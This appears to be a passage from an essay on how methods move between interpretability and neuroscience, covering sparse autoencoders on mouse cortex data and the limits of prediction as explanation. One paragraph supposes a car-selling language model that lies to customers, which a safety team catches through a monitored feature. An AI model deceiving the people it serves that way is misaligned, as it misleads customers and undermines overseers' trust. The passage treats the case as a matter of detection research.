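Mineault's group calls the transfer of methods from interpretability to neuroscience underexplored, but it has begun. Sparse coding started as a theory of the visual cortex, was taken up in work on language models, and is now used to study the visual cortex again. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) adds a TopK sparse autoencoder to a transformer trained on recordings from 256 mice over hundreds of sessions. Brain recordings have no ready-made vocabulary like the tokens of a text, so patterns that recur across animals are hard to find. The autoencoder lets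 researchers look for them among a small number of active features.

These features describe the activations of the transformer, which is only a model of the data. A feature that responds to upward motion would show that a network can detect upward motion from the recordings, but not that any cell in the mouse detects it.

The same gap appears in a larger project that Serre and Pavlick discuss. Researchers trained a network to predict activity in the mouse visual cortex from calcium imaging, which makes active cells glow. The network predicted responses to new kinds of stimuli and in new animals. Its learned weights also contained information about the neurons' types, the shapes of their branches and their connections. But Serre and Pavlick judge that this match with anatomy is partial and does not reveal how the cortex computes.

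Researchers have good reason to be cautious about what a model's accurate predictions show. In one study, models trained on simulated orbits that followed Newton's laws predicted the orbits accurately but failed at related physics tasks, so they had apparently not learned those laws. Centaur, a model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, sometimes predicts well even without information about the task. According to The Transmitter's *AI in neuroscience* page, neuroscientists are divided over whether models that predict brain responses will help explain brains.

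A more modest use is to take hypotheses from models and test them on brains. Serre and Pavlick propose this for the directions that turn "good" into "bad" or "bueno". Researchers could record a bilingual person's brain responses to pairs such as "dog" and "perro" or "house" and "casa", and average the change from English to Spanish. They would then add this average to the response to "good" and check whether the result was closer to the response to "bueno" than to those for other Spanish words.

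Opposites would be a poor choice for this simple version, because a fixed step that leads from "good" to "bad" can't also lead from "bad" to "good". A language model can get around this because its later layers process the added vector further. A brain might do something similar, but adding up recordings would not reveal it.

### People with a foot in both fields

Evidence about who has moved between the fields is mostly anecdotal. The Cosyne attendee describes colleagues leaving for AI research as a trend rather than a rule, and gives no numbers.

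Author lists and conference programmes give more concrete evidence of exchange between the fields. N. Apurva Ratan Murty co-wrote both the comparison of face-selective units with human brain scans and Hu's principles. Wes Gurnee co-wrote *Multilevel Interpretability* with neuroscientists in 2024, then Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. William Dorrell works on theories of what an optimal neural code would look like. The programme of CCN (2026), a conference on cognitive computational neuroscience, lists his theory of mixed selectivity in neural circuits. In May 2026 he was due to present a similar theory of what sparse autoencoders extract at PRISM, a Harvard reading club that compares interpretability in the two fields. His work is perhaps the clearest example of someone applying one field's way of asking questions, as well as a technique, to the other.

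### A deadline and a standard of explanation

Neuroscientists and AI safety researchers both want to know how a network produces its behaviour, but for different purposes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, lists the aims as evaluating, predicting and controlling what models do, and treats it as an open question whether understanding models makes them safer. *Multilevel Interpretability* similarly suggests judging success by whether researchers get better at fixing models or training better ones. Serre and Pavlick hold brain science to a different standard, under which predicting well is not enough, and point out that Ptolemy's epicycles predicted the motion of the planets well but were a false account of it.

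A safety team might reasonably settle for a feature that predicts lying without explaining it. Suppose the car-selling model lies in 100 of 10,000 conversations, and the feature is active in 90 of those and in 1 per cent of the honest ones. A reviewer who read the 189 flagged conversations would catch 90 of the 100 lies. The team could start right away, without knowing whether the model uses the feature at all, though a neuroscientist would correctly object that the team hadn't explained anything yet.

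But if the feature tracks commissions, it will miss lies told for other reasons. So the team can't ignore the scientific standard altogether, but it has to decide which parts it has the resources to meet.

According to Mineault's group, the capacity to record from neurons with electrodes doubles about every 5.2 years, while the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. Over three years, the upper end of Olah's window, recording capacity would grow by half and computing power by a factor of 12 to 64. New brain data will therefore probably contribute little in that time, whereas neuroscientists' experience with weak inferences is available now.

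A neuroscientist can also spend ten years on the mouse cortex knowing it will still be there to study, whereas a company may replace a language model before anyone has worked out what one of its features does. Safety researchers might therefore do better to begin with Hu's last principle and check whether a feature, or the steps it belongs to, reappears in the next model before they spend months on the details.
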